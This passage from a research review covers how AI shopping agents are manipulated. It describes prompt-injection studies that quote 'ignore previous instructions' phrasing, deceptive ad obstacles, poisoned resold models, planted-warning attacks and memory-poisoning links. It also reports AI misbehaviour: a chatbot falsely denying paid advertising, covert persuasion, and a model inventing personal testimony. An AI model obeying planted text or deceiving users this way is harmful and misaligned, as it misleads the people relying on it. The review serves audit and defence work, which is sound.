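An agent could instead require several sources to agree. Luo and Chen tested a filter that accepted a brand only if it appeared in at least four of the ten retrieved pages. It caught 90% of the invented brands but also discarded 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Good headphones from a little-known maker would be unlikely to pass.

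They also tried ranking pages from news media and brands' own sites first and user-written pages last. Across six models, this reduced recommendations of the invented brands from 50% to 42% of trials without discarding any products. However, it would also move paid newspaper coverage up the list.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) combine wider searching with a way of merging repeated claims. They tested the combination on 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from the Chinese shopping platforms JD and Taobao.

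The first part, Forage, looks for product features that are rare in the results so far, adds one to the query and searches again. If the first search for headphones returns mostly noise-cancelling models, the next might be for "headphones long battery life", which could bring in the Alder. On JD, Forage's results covered 24% of the features in a category, compared with 16% when the extra searches used random features. Every search goes to the same shop, so Forage can't find products that the shop doesn't return.

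The second part, Sieve, turns reviews into a list of claims about specific features. It discards general praise such as "amazing, buy it now" and merges claims that mean the same thing. If 50 reviews say the Birch's battery lasts all week, the agent sees that claim once.

To test Sieve, the researchers took the lowest-ranked product in each category and added invented claims about its features to every review. With GPT-5.5 and no defence, the product rose 40 places. It rose 32 with *SCI-Defense* (2026), which looks for signs of manipulation in the text, and 14 with Sieve. Sieve was more effective when the researchers added empty praise to every review instead. The product then rose two places with the full system and 13 with a version that didn't merge repeated claims.

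Sieve doesn't check whether claims are true, so a seller can mislead users with a single convincing lie. It also ignores how many people made each claim, which can be useful information. For example, it treats a complaint about a broken hinge the same whether it came from one buyer or 500.

The full system also needs more computation. With GPT-5.5 on Taobao, one recommendation used about 197,000 tokens instead of 87,000 and took 34 seconds instead of 20. The share of relevant products in the top ten, as judged by another language model, rose from 56.0% to 58.2%. That is roughly one more relevant product in every four or five lists, which may not justify the extra computation when nobody is manipulating the reviews. An operator could avoid some of the extra computation by preparing Sieve's lists of claims in advance.

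Agents could also learn from what happens after a recommendation. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulated markets in which shopping platforms competed for a user's agent. Explanations that mentioned only a product's good points took 73–78% of first places. When the agent connected each platform's past behaviour with the user's later feedback, that share fell to 36–41%, and users became more likely to buy a relevant product. This should work best for frequent purchases such as groceries. Someone who buys headphones every few years gives an agent little feedback, unless the operator pools it across users.

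## Recognising promotion built to mislead an agent

Some promotion works by making an agent mistake an advertiser's text for something else, such as a user's request, a technical notice or an independent health warning. Praise and careful page editing can also win an agent's recommendation, but the agent can still weigh them against facts such as price and battery life. Misleading promotion seldom carries a label or an affiliate code, so an auditor has to recognise it in other ways.

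### Persuading an agent and deceiving it

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, distinguish ads that appeal to a reader's judgement, by making a claim the reader can assess and reject, from ads that exploit how the reader processes information. They concede that the boundary isn't always clear. The word "world-class" seems to sway some agents without giving them anything to assess, yet few people would call it fraud.

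A more practical test is whether the text would still work if the agent were told who wrote it and why. "Softer ear pads than the Alder" passes, because an agent can consider that claim even when it comes from the Birch's maker. A hidden note saying the user has already chosen the Birch fails, because it works only if the agent mistakes the maker's words for the user's.

| Sign | How an auditor can check | Possible innocent explanation |
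|---|---|---|
| The agent receives text that people can't see | Compare the page's code with what a browser displays | Product data for search engines, or a copyright notice |
| The text gives the agent orders | Read the raw page or tool result | A form that asks bots to identify themselves |
| The text misdescribes what is happening on the page | Open the page and see whether the problem exists | A real cookie notice or error message |
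| A saved note favours a company | Ask the user, and look for the conversation that created the note | The user asked the agent to save it |
| An unfamiliar claim matters only because of what other pages say | Find out who published those pages and whether anyone independent confirms them | A new ingredient or regulation |

Since each sign has an innocent explanation, the auditor should also remove the suspicious text and check whether the recommendation changes. Showing that someone meant to deceive requires other evidence, such as a link between the seller and the pages that support its claim.

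### Commands hidden in web pages

Indirect prompt injections, which are commands planted in content an agent reads, are still rare on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases, then excluded matches in tutorials and news articles about the attack. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan servers directly, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

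Most of these injections had nothing to do with selling. Many were meant to make AI systems produce nonsense, and others were meant to stop them from reusing personal data or copyrighted text. About a tenth (1,521) were meant to improve someone's reputation, including 1,040 that promoted content or products and came from only 35 hosts. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

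The commands rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models summarising web pages, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell comments from the article. An operator that converts pages to plain text therefore removes some of the agent's protection.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly tried to replace the model's task. However, their search could find only injections that used known phrases, many of them variations on "ignore previous instructions", so it would probably have missed subtler messages.

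Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar scan, which also found businesses trying to make assistants promote them over rivals. One of the commands seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Google reports that malicious injections, which include data theft and destruction, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It counts promotion separately, so this rise doesn't show that promotional injections are increasing.

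Developers have reduced the risk but not removed it. Google's security team calls indirect prompt injection an evolving threat and doesn't expect a one-time fix (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

### Bought ad space, resold access and altered models

An advertiser can put misleading text on a website it doesn't control by buying ad space there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdInject* with agents that operate a web browser. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the agent or its task and could supply only ordinary text, images and links. Their ad was designed to look like an obstacle the agent had to clear before continuing, and it didn't mention a product.

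On one set of web tasks, a simple agent using GPT-4o clicked the ad in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on how it viewed the page. With Claude 3.7, the range was 38% to 67%. The agents usually still completed the task about as often as they did without the ad, so a user who saw only the result might notice nothing. A check for hidden text would have missed the ad because it was in plain view.

Both models are now old, and the ads ran on the researchers' own server, so they did not go through the review in which a real advertising network might have rejected them. However, some networks use AI to review ads, and scammers have tried to mislead those systems too. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments. The scammers hid text on the page to convince any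 AI reviewer that the ad had already passed its checks. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

The promotion can also enter outside the web page and the tool result. Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, describe two routes:

- A reseller offers cheap access to a well-known model. It sits between the user and the model's developer, so it can add promotional text to each request or edit the answer on its way back.
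- Someone downloads an open model, retrains it to favour certain products or websites, and publishes the altered copy for others to use.

Guo and colleagues say they first noticed the practice when they saw people in underground markets distributing models altered to send traffic to gambling sites, but they don't say how many. In their own demonstration of the first route, Gemini 2.5 recommended an invented gambling site in response to a question about investing. It also gave Tokyo as the capital of Australia, another claim they had planted. The demonstration shows that the route is cheap and easy, but it consists of a few examples with no success rate.

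An auditor who suspects a reseller can send the same questions directly to the model's developer and compare the answers over several runs. For an open model, the auditor can check that the file is identical to the one the original developer published.

### A true claim and a planted warning

All of these methods try to make a model depart from its trained behaviour. Davidson and colleagues studied a method that relies on that behaviour instead. They call it an "on-policy attack", where "policy" means the way a model has been trained to act.

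Suppose the Birch's maker claims in its listing that the ear pads contain no "blizyester". The claim is true, because blizyester doesn't exist. An agent that doesn't know the word searches for it and finds pages the maker planted that link it to dementia. The agent then recommends the Birch as the safe choice and rates the Alder lower, since the Alder's listing doesn't mention blizyester.

A warning about an invented substance takes advantage of three qualities that developers want in an agent: accepting that there are new things its training didn't cover, being careful when something might hurt the user, and giving a clear recommendation. An invented substance works better than a real one because the model has no knowledge that contradicts the warning, and searches for the name return no competing pages.

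Davidson and colleagues tested the idea on real listings of four kinds: beauty products, food supplements, job advertisements and holiday rentals. In the main trials, a model ranked seven listings, one of which carried a "does not contain" claim or its equivalent for jobs and rentals. The team compared how often that listing reached the top two in the same lists with and without the claim. They ran 250 trials for each model and kind of listing under the main conditions, using five invented names, five warnings and ten samples of listings.

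A simulated search tool always returned a warning written to look like the summary of an academic paper. Nothing was planted on the web, so the results show what happens after an agent has searched and found a planted page. In other trials, the agent saw only the claim or received the warning in the user's message.

The table combines the results for eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with the altered listing in the middle of the list.

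| Kind of listing | Claim only | Claim and search result | Claim and warning in the user's message, before the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |
| Job advertisements | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |

The claim alone had little effect in most cases. Adding the search result raised the altered listing's chances by 10 to 17 percentage points for three kinds of listing. The 5-point rise for rentals was within the margin of error. The warning was far more effective when it seemed to come from the user and appeared before the listings.

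### Why Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more exposed

The averages hide large differences between models. For most kinds of listing, the planted search result helped the altered listing with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With GPT 5.4, the Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it tended to make no difference or to lower the listing's rank. A seller who tried this could therefore sell less to people whose agents run on GPT 5.4.

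The models' written explanations suggest why. In a sample of 50 answers per model and kind of listing, the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the claim at face value in 70% to 100% of answers, except for Haiku on rentals, where the figure was 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also sometimes adopted the planted text's argument that a rival's silence did not prove it was safe. For beauty products, Opus often checked the full ingredient lists and found that none of the seven products contained the substance, but it could still count the explicit guarantee in the altered listing's favour.

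GPT 5.4 and its smaller version mostly ignored the claim. When they mentioned it, they often treated it as confusing or badly written copy. The Grok models accepted it less consistently than Claude, and Grok 4.3 often counted it as just one feature among several. Davidson and colleagues think training models to give tool results less weight than users' messages probably explains part of the resistance. This fits the table's last column, where a warning in the user's message worked on almost every model, including GPT 5.4.

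GPT 5.4's resistance is weak evidence that it can detect deception, because it almost never described the claim as manipulation. An agent that skips over unfamiliar ingredients might also skip over a genuine safety warning. Claude Opus 4.8 was more susceptible but flagged manipulation more often, in 6% to 10% of its answers after a search. In at least one case it called the warning fabricated and still promoted the listing.

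Misunderstanding also partly explains the weaker effect on rentals. The invented names used for rentals sounded like tenants' rights, so five of the eight models sometimes interpreted "not subject to" one of them as a disadvantage.

The exposed models were also likely to search for the invented names. Both Claude models did so consistently, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so often. Davidson and colleagues call their search rates a lower bound because they allowed each agent only one search. But the instructions asked agents to do whatever they needed to be confident about the ingredients or conditions, which probably encouraged searching. An agent told only to find good headphones might search less.

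### Why the usual filters miss it

A filter for hidden commands doesn't flag the listing, because its text is visible and contains no command. Fact-checking the listing doesn't help, because its claim is true and the false statements are all on other websites. A filter on the agent's answer also misses the problem, because the answer looks like an ordinary recommendation with a safety reason. Software that looks for strange wording is little help, since real listings are full of odd brand names and ingredients.

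An agent told to reject every unfamiliar name would reject new ingredients and new laws along with made-up substances. When the researchers asked directly whether the invented substance was real, most models usually said it wasn't. The researchers also asked models to rate how real a set of real and invented names seemed, then calculated how often a model rated a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was at least 98% for names that had been known for decades, but only 56% to 71% for real names that first appeared in 2026.

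This objection is weaker against checking the warning itself. When asked about the planted paper summary, seven of the eight models identified it as fake in at least 98% of trials. The researchers didn't ask the same question about genuine summaries, so it is unclear how many real warnings such a check would discard. The check would still be worth testing, particularly because more reasoning alone did little to protect the exposed models.

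### The advice to developers and platforms

Davidson and colleagues advise developers to test how an agent's good qualities work in combination. An agent that avoids a harmful product would pass a test of caution, and one that looks up an unknown ingredient would pass a test of openness, yet the two qualities together allowed the planted warning to work. This advice is sound and fairly easy to follow, since a developer can run the published experiment on each new model. Such testing helps find the weakness but doesn't show how to fix it without making the agent ignore real dangers.

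They also examined the listing rules of 15 shopping, job and rental platforms. All 15 require sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, but none forbids content designed to manipulate an AI agent. They propose an "instruction integrity" rule that would ban both commands to agents and content designed to make an agent fetch and trust material the seller has anticipated.

The rule would give a platform clear grounds to remove the blizyester listing. It needs careful wording, though, because an honest "latex-free" label may also send an agent to search for latex, and the seller can predict what the agent will find. Only the seller of the blizyester-free headphones planted the results, so a workable rule would cover a seller's conduct on other websites as well as the text of the listing.

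Enforcement would be difficult. Davidson and colleagues accept that platforms can't investigate every claim and suggest spot checks. A marketplace could also ask sellers to identify any substance they say a product doesn't contain, for example by citing its entry in a recognised ingredient register. This would work better for cosmetics than for job advertisements, and sellers might have to wait for a register to list a new substance.

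Existing law may cover the scheme. The FTC judges an ad by its overall impression, so a true sentence in the listing probably wouldn't excuse the false studies behind it. Proving that the seller published those studies is harder.

### False pages in real searches

Davidson and colleagues report no real seller using their method. However, there is evidence that AI systems find and repeat planted pages. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes making up a claim on his website that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim to people, but according to Futurism, Claude didn't. This single test with a silly claim is weak evidence of how Claude would treat a planted page that looks like medical research.

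Chinese state television ran a more commercial test in March 2026. China Media Project (2026) reports that an industry insider used software sold openly online to invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, and reviews of it from fictional customers and experts. A popular chatbot was soon recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were. According to Caixin Global (2026), the insider had generated just over ten articles.

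The same programme looked at companies that sell this as a service. According to CGTN (2026), one claimed in its sales pitch that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a product in the top three on almost any AI platform. Some providers also offered "competitor-smearing", the closest reported practice to the planted warnings in the experiment. The reports don't show how many real customers received a changed recommendation.

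### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

The clearest evidence of ordinary companies trying to mislead assistants comes from Microsoft (2026). Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request. Microsoft found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The visitor gets the summary and may never notice the second instruction.

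Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one was a security company. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that marketers can add to a website.

These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred when it tested them. The sample covers only links that appeared in email.

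A successful attempt to mislead an agent could have lasting effects. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) predicts that a note planted in an agent's memory will influence every request that recalls it, because software supplies memory to the model as trusted context. In the laboratory tests reported in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a single planted item could affect an agent's behaviour in later sessions, though the size of the effect varied widely between memory systems. A planted note may also resemble the most effective condition in the blizyester experiment, because it can reach the model before any listings and appear to express the user's own wishes. Davidson and colleagues didn't test memory, so this is only a plausible comparison.

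As a defence, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) proposes that an assistant should save something only when the user types a request for it, never because of an instruction in a document. This should stop a command hidden in a web page or an uploaded file. It may not stop the summary button, which puts the company's words where the user's typed request would normally be. To stop that too, the application would also need to mark text that came from a link, or ask the user before saving anything from it.

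Users can check for planted notes, since most assistants let them read and delete saved memories. Microsoft suggests deleting any they don't remember creating. It also advises companies to search their email and chat logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A company that finds such a link can check the assistant's memory to see whether the attempt to plant a note worked.

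Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is less reliable. In the blizyester experiment, about 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented substance implied a different change in ranking from the one that had occurred. If a user finds a note calling the Birch's maker a trusted source, a better check is to delete the note, start a new conversation and ask for commuter headphones again.

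## Checking whether users notice the advertising

Sales records don't show whether a user who bought an advertised product on an agent's advice noticed the ad and liked the offer, or had no idea that anyone had paid to promote it. To find out, an auditor has to ask the people who read the agent's answers. In the experiments so far, most people didn't notice the advertising when a chatbot worked it into its advice.

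### Four things to measure

An auditor should check separately whether people notice an ad, understand who paid for it, choose differently because of it, and trust the assistant less afterwards, since one doesn't imply another. A user may remember the advertised product but mistake the ad for ordinary advice, or read "Sponsored" without knowing whether the shop or the maker paid. Another may know who paid and still buy the product.

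The order of the questions matters because people who hear the word "advertising" start looking for it. The safest order is to record each person's choice, then ask what they thought of the answer, and then whether anything seemed promoted. Questions about trust belong both before and after the auditor reveals the ad. A comparison group that saw no ads shows how often people suspect advertising that isn't there.

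### A chatbot with ads in its answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 people in the US that they were testing its personality. The final version came out in December 2025 as *Ads That Talk Back*. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The software assigned each conversation a topic, picked one of ten related products at random and had the model work it into the answer. It also inferred each user's age, interests and personality from the chat to personalise the ads.

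About a third of the participants saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the response. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used GPT-3.5.

Between 67% and 88% of people in the four ad groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources, which made the answers seem more credible.

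About half of the 58 people who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and no more than four clicked it to learn which products were ads and why they had appeared. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and the chatbot said no, so users who suspect an ad can't find out for certain by asking the assistant.

Of the six groups, the one that used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, credibility, convincingness and relevance. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings, although people still found the labelled version more helpful and credible than GPT-4o without ads. An operator that watches its ratings would have a reason to leave the label off. The differences are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people and the comparisons cover only two old models.

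Some ads also appeared in text meant for people outside the conversation. One participant, a teacher, asked for a cover letter and got one with a sentence about creating classroom materials with Canva. An employer who read the letter would see no label and wouldn't know that a chatbot had added the product.

### The sponsored-books experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both what people chose and what they noticed. In early 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

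One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The results didn't differ significantly between models.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
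| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself make much difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled that share.

For the detection score, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the share of the named books that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. In the group whose chatbot openly persuaded without labels, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

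0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179.

People who suspected something were therefore usually right about which book it was. Most simply didn't suspect anything.

The models seldom made outright false claims. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they added caveats about the rivals. Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the model had hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because Salvi and colleagues didn't control which techniques the models used. Auditors can still check for uneven treatment, since an answer can favour the Birch without containing anything false if it gives the Alder one dull sentence and a warning. When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the gap in length shrank to 29 words.

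### What the labels changed

Participants in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" beside those books. More than half still chose one. Salvi and colleagues correctly conclude that labels do not significantly reduce persuasion, but the size of any effect is uncertain. The labelled group chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the unlabelled group, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the labels may have had no effect or may have cut the rate by as much as 12 points. The researchers also ran the two groups in separate studies two weeks apart.

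The detection score of 35.1% comes from a question about bias, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. Someone can read "Sponsored" and still think the chatbot gave fair advice. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't see the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. An auditor should therefore ask separately whether users noticed the label and whether they thought the advice was biased.

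### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots had genuinely persuaded people, who would otherwise have given up the sponsored books more readily.

I think this reads too much into the test. About two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few people in any group were strongly attached to their choice. The sponsored books were also picked at random, so they should have been as good on average as the rest. A real sponsor may be selling something worse, as the maker of the Birch is.

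The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. About 35% had kept the book, so a 5-point fall is a net loss of roughly one in seven of them.

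The labelled group lost as many as the others, even though its members had known about the sponsorship from the start. Salvi and colleagues see this as a warning to the industry that trust built in conversation may be especially fragile. But the test measured how much people wanted the book, not whether they would use the chatbot again. In Tang and colleagues' study, 22 of the 179 participants said that ads or product placement had lowered their trust in the chatbot. Both experiments lasted a single session, so neither shows what happens to trust over months of use.

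### Live ads in ChatGPT

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published by Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues in August 2026, audits the ads that OpenAI shows to users. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. In more than 127,000 conversations, the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads appeared below the answers, clearly separate from the text, and generally promoted a company rather than a particular product.

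Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income, or about a third for an extra $20,000. The audit couldn't establish why. Advertisers may have targeted certain audiences, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads.

Simulated accounts also can't show whether a person would notice an ad, understand it or act on it. The auditors saw only the finished screen, so if a company had paid to change the answer itself, there might have been no ad card to collect. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar point about users, who can't check for subtle favouritism without access to OpenAI's training data and methods. This limits what outsiders can verify, but it isn't evidence of favouritism by OpenAI.

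SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts through ChatGPT and found ads on 25.94% of them. Search Engine Land's *Study* reports that every ad appeared below the answer and contained a single offer. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source in 96.37% of cases. This fits OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers, but it is weak evidence because an answer can recommend a company without citing it.

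SE Ranking also found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. OpenAI says it doesn't place ads near personal health conversations. Both may be true, since a commercial question about healthcare isn't necessarily personal, but outsiders can't see how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

Users who notice an ad can open a menu on the card for more information. Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), a guide from a marketing company, describes an "About this ad" option that shows who paid and why the ad appeared. Few people may open it, since few clicked the label in Tang's experiment. Another option lets users ask ChatGPT about the advertised product. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can refer back to that conversation in later chats if the user has chat history switched on. A user can therefore unintentionally bring an ad that was shown separately into the model's context.

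### Where people would rather see an ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare positions for the same ad. They matched each of 258 conversations with one ad and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They made each version with and without a "Sponsored" marker. People then saw two positions at a time and answered questions including which version read more smoothly, which ad was easier to notice, which they trusted more and which they preferred overall.

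To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers gave each position a strength, *v*. Leaving out ties and the order in which people saw the two versions,

P(position A preferred to B) = *v*(A) ÷ (*v*(A) + *v*(B)).

The four strengths add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference. A position with a strength of 0.4 would beat one with a strength of 0.2 two-thirds of the time.

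People tended to prefer positions that made an ad harder to see. Adding the "Sponsored" marker shifted their preference towards placing the ad at the end of the answer. Advertisers' and users' interests therefore conflict, because the ads users don't mind are often easy to overlook.

The 18,576 judgements come from 3,096 comparisons with six questions each. In each pair, either both versions had the marker or neither did, so the results can't show whether people prefer labelled ads to unlabelled ones. The readers also knew they were judging ads, so the benchmark indicates what people prefer rather than what they notice unprompted.

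A language model may be an unreliable substitute for a human user in an audit, even if it saves money. Ai and colleagues tested eight models in that role, and even the most consistent reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave lower scores to answers with ads in every category of a standard conversation test, while human participants rated GPT-4o's answers more highly when they contained ads.

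### Separate blocks, labels and unlabelled mentions

None of these experiments tested all three formats side by side, so the comparison has to draw on different studies.

| Format | Do people notice? | Does it change choices? | What is left if the ad is removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate block below the answer | Auditors could easily tell ChatGPT's ads from its answers, but they didn't test users | Not tested | The whole answer |
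| Label on an ad inside the answer | About half noticed Tang's label | 55.5% chose a sponsored book from a persuasive chatbot | Text that may still favour the sponsor |
| Unlabelled mention | Most noticed a brand, but fewer saw an ad | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, or 40.7% when the chatbot hid its intent | Text that may still favour the sponsor, if anyone can find the ad |

The separate block looks like the best of the three for users, mainly because someone who never notices it still gets the same advice. Qiu and Mei found in official documentation that most large platforms had settled on separate, labelled units of this kind by May 2026. A label inside the answer takes much more work, because the reader has to see it, work out which sentences it covers and then discount them. Salvi's results suggest that many people don't manage the last step.

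A block protects the user only if the model that writes the answer has no instruction to favour the sponsor. The books looked alike on the screen in the neutral and persuasive chatbots' carousels, but the chatbots described them differently.

### Software that finds or removes ads

Software could in principle detect ads that readers miss. For *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), researchers had a language model insert ads into real answers from AI search engines, which gave them 6,041 answers with known ads for training and testing detectors. The inserted sentences shared very little vocabulary, even within one subject area, so a list of typical advertising words would catch few of them.

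The accuracy of such detectors on answers from today's models seems to be unknown. We can't infer it from a score on the 2024 collection, because newer models can write more subtly when told to, as the hidden persuasion in the books experiment showed. A detector also has to be very accurate to be useful when ads are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an ad, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 45 answers with ads and about 48 without, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

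Software that checks only the text of an answer can flag promotional language, but it can't show that someone paid for it. "The Birch has softer ear pads" reads the same whether the maker paid for the sentence or the model based it on reviews. In the 2024 collection, the researchers knew which sentences were ads because they had inserted them.

Removing an ad is even harder. In the pilot study *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023), readers found product mentions within a recipe quite subtle, but often felt that a closing line about "the unique taste of Nescafé" gave the advertising away. A filter could delete that line and leave Nescafé in the recipe. In Tang's experiment, asking the chatbot to remove its ads had mixed results. GPT-4o generally complied when frustrated users asked, but GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant repeatedly asked for no product links and still found a website in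 the finished cover letter.

There is currently better evidence for preventing sponsored recommendations than for relying on users to notice them. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable option nearly eliminated sponsored flight recommendations.

### Whether labelled ads are worth having

The case for advertising is that it lets people use language models, which are expensive to run, without paying. Relevant ads can also help people find products they would want. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes from a February 2026 poll of 409 people in the US, UK and Canada that the vast majority of consumers will accept some ads in exchange for free search. They care about how easily they can ignore the ads, what happens to their data and whether the answers stay unbiased. The poll wasn't representative of the three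 countries.

Some evidence suggests that people find such ads useful. In Tang's experiment, 27 participants asked the chatbot follow-up questions about advertised products, and a few thought ads would suit a grocery shop's chatbot. But overall, participants named more drawbacks than benefits, and 26 mentioned manipulation. Live targeting is also imperfect, since SE Ranking found that about one in seven ChatGPT ads had nothing to do with the prompt.

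Relevance also makes an ad harder to recognise when the ad is inside an answer rather than in a labelled block. One of Tang's participants got a story that mentioned Marvel and didn't think of it as promotion, explaining, "It was relevant."

Critics object more to the incentive advertising creates than to any particular ad. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer writes that ads bring in a second customer with more money than the user, so the developer will start shaping its users to suit advertisers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that the AI industry is repeating what social media companies did with people's attention. Neither essay shows that advertising has already changed ChatGPT's answers. Their concern is still reasonable, because in the books experiment a single instruction to the chatbot raised sponsored choices from 26.8% to 61.2%, and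 an operator short of money could add such an instruction at any time.

OpenAI already earns substantial ad revenue from blocks below the answer, so the need to fund free access doesn't justify putting paid persuasion inside the answer. An operator that wants to do this would have to defend it on other grounds and explain why most of the people it persuaded in such a test never knew they were being persuaded.

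## Checking AI systems that write promotion, including AI influencers

AI systems can write the posts, reviews and testimonials that shopping agents later read. An auditor who traces a recommendation back to such a post also has to examine the system that wrote it to find out how a sponsor's message got into the post.

### One post from brief to publication

Suppose the maker of the Birch hires an agency that runs an AI influencer, a social media persona with AI-generated images, voice or posts. The persona, Maya, is 29 and takes the train to work. The agency's language model works from four inputs.

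| Input | What it contains | What it adds to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Promote the Birch to commuters, stress comfort, name no rivals | The product, and silence about the Alder |
| Persona | Maya is chatty and talks about her own life | A first-person story |
| Reference material | The product sheet and Maya's ten most popular posts | The battery life, and a habit of strong claims |
| Reward | Clicks on the link | The choice between drafts |

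One draft mentions soft ear pads and a 30-hour battery. Another reads, "Three weeks of train rides and my ears still feel great." The agency's software shows each draft to a small audience, and the second gets twice as many clicks. The agency publishes it with a generated picture of Maya wearing the Birch. A month later, a shopping agent reads the post and tells its user that commuters find the Birch comfortable.

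Nobody asked the AI influencer to lie, but it was asked for a personal story about something it can't hear, so it made up three weeks of train rides. That version then got more clicks. An auditor who read only the brief would find an ordinary marketing request, so it's worth asking for all four inputs and the rejected drafts.

### Training a model on what sells

Maya's clicks were only used to choose between two drafts. A company can also use customers' choices to train the model itself. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this training affects the model's honesty. The title alludes to an essay about how competition pushes everyone to give up something they value.

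They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and descriptions of electronics from Amazon. For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different life stories, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most customers preferred, discards the other, and makes the model more likely to write pitches like the one it kept.
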